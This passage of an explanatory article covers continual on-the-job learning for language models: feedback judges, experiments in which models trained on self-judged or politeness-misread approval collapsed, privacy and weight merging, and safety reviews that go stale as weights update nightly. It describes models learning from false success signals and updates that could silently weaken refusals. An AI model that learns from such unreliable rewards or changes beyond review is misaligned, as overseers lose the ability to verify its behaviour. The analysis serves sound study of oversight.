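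$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to stay silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being useful.

Few products suit continued learning as well as code completion, because programmers respond to each short suggestion within seconds. Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may accept a line today and find a bug in it next week.

As Javed pointed out, one user's habits have little effect on a model that learns from all its users. The start-up Trajectory, which adapts a model to each client, comes closer to the specific training employees get. But a single client supplies far fewer examples, so each wrong lesson does more harm.

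### Deciding which feedback to trust

In Patel's sketch of learning on the job, the developer trains the model on work that got a thumbs up. Kongsilp's experiments show how this can go wrong. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop. Every night it trained a small added module on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge and followed 127 such models for two weeks to a year.

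When the judge had accurate information about whether each purchase was right, the average score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Giving it the user's reaction did not help. After a year of learning this way, five models averaged 5, below their starting score.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge the users' reactions. An early version scored politeness as approval. When a shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left without buying anything, it recorded a complete success. Three of the five shopping models that used this judge collapsed after training on one to three of these mis-scored failures on the first night.

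An improved judge ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though almost all their lessons were correct. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from the judge that was given the outcome. Kongsilp does not know why their scores fell.

A judge of users' reactions cannot correct for what the users do not know. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see the database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for incorrect changes. About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% within a month. Our nurse could make the same mistake if she thanked her model for a tidy note without noticing that an allergy was missing.

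These were very small models with simulated users, and the successful shopping models learned little except to complete a purchase. A larger model might judge its own work better, although even the 32-billion-weight model that Kongsilp used to label reactions mistook half of the politely unhappy ones for approval. Companies would do better to train on results they can verify, such as a returned item or a reopened support case, even if these arrive weeks later.

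### Privacy and merging

A nurse's corrections often contain facts about patients. The hospital can find and delete these facts if they are stored in a notes file, but deletion is much harder once they have changed the model's weights. Search Engine Journal calls removing one fact without damaging others an open research problem. A model shared between hospitals might also repeat one hospital's patient details to another.

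Kongsilp proposes training the model on the user's device. This keeps the data there, but it limits the model's size and means that each copy learns separately. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt expect AI to make up for slow learning by sharing lessons between thousands of copies. Copies on users' devices could share what they learn by sending only their weight changes to a central server, but these changes can still reveal something about the data, and the server has to combine them.

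Averaging the changes does not always work. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and should multiply it by 4 in total. One copy learns the weights 4 and 1, and another learns 1 and 4. Both are right, but averaging them gives the weights 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25. Copies that have only just separated are usually similar enough for averaging to work, but the problem grows as they learn more on their own.

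A developer can instead train one model to imitate all the copies, as DeepSeek did with its experts. This avoids the arithmetic problem but takes another training run, and it can't resolve real conflicts between what the copies have learned. If one ward puts allergies first and another puts medicines first, a shared model has to learn which ward it is working for. Separate modules for each ward would keep both habits, but one ward's module would learn nothing from the other's mistakes.

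### Safety tests that expire

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it follows its rules. The results apply to the weights they tested. The Rio Times points out that a model that has edited itself is no longer the version that passed review, and the same is true of a model that trains overnight.

Even correct lessons can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. In the customer-service test, some of Kongsilp's models learned only from airline and retail tasks that they had actually completed. The larger ones improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which they had not practised. A company that tested only airline bookings would have approved the update. An update could also weaken a model's refusal to give out patients' details without anyone noticing.

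If a full safety review takes two weeks and the model changes every night, the version in use is always about 14 updates ahead of the last one reviewed. The developer could collect a month's lessons and review them as one update, which is safer but makes the model learn more slowly. Or it could run a short test every night, keep the previous weights in case something goes wrong, and save the full review for larger changes. Because small changes can add up, each short test should compare the model with the last fully reviewed version as well as with the previous night's. If a thousand clients each have their own module, the developer has a thousand models to test.

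Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model after it has been tested for safety as well as task performance, although their own experiments measured only task performance. They argue that people can read and undo the edits because each one is a short program. The edits are easy to undo, but a reviewer who reads that 48 layers have changed by 0.5 can't tell from the program whether the model will now give a different answer about a patient's insulin.
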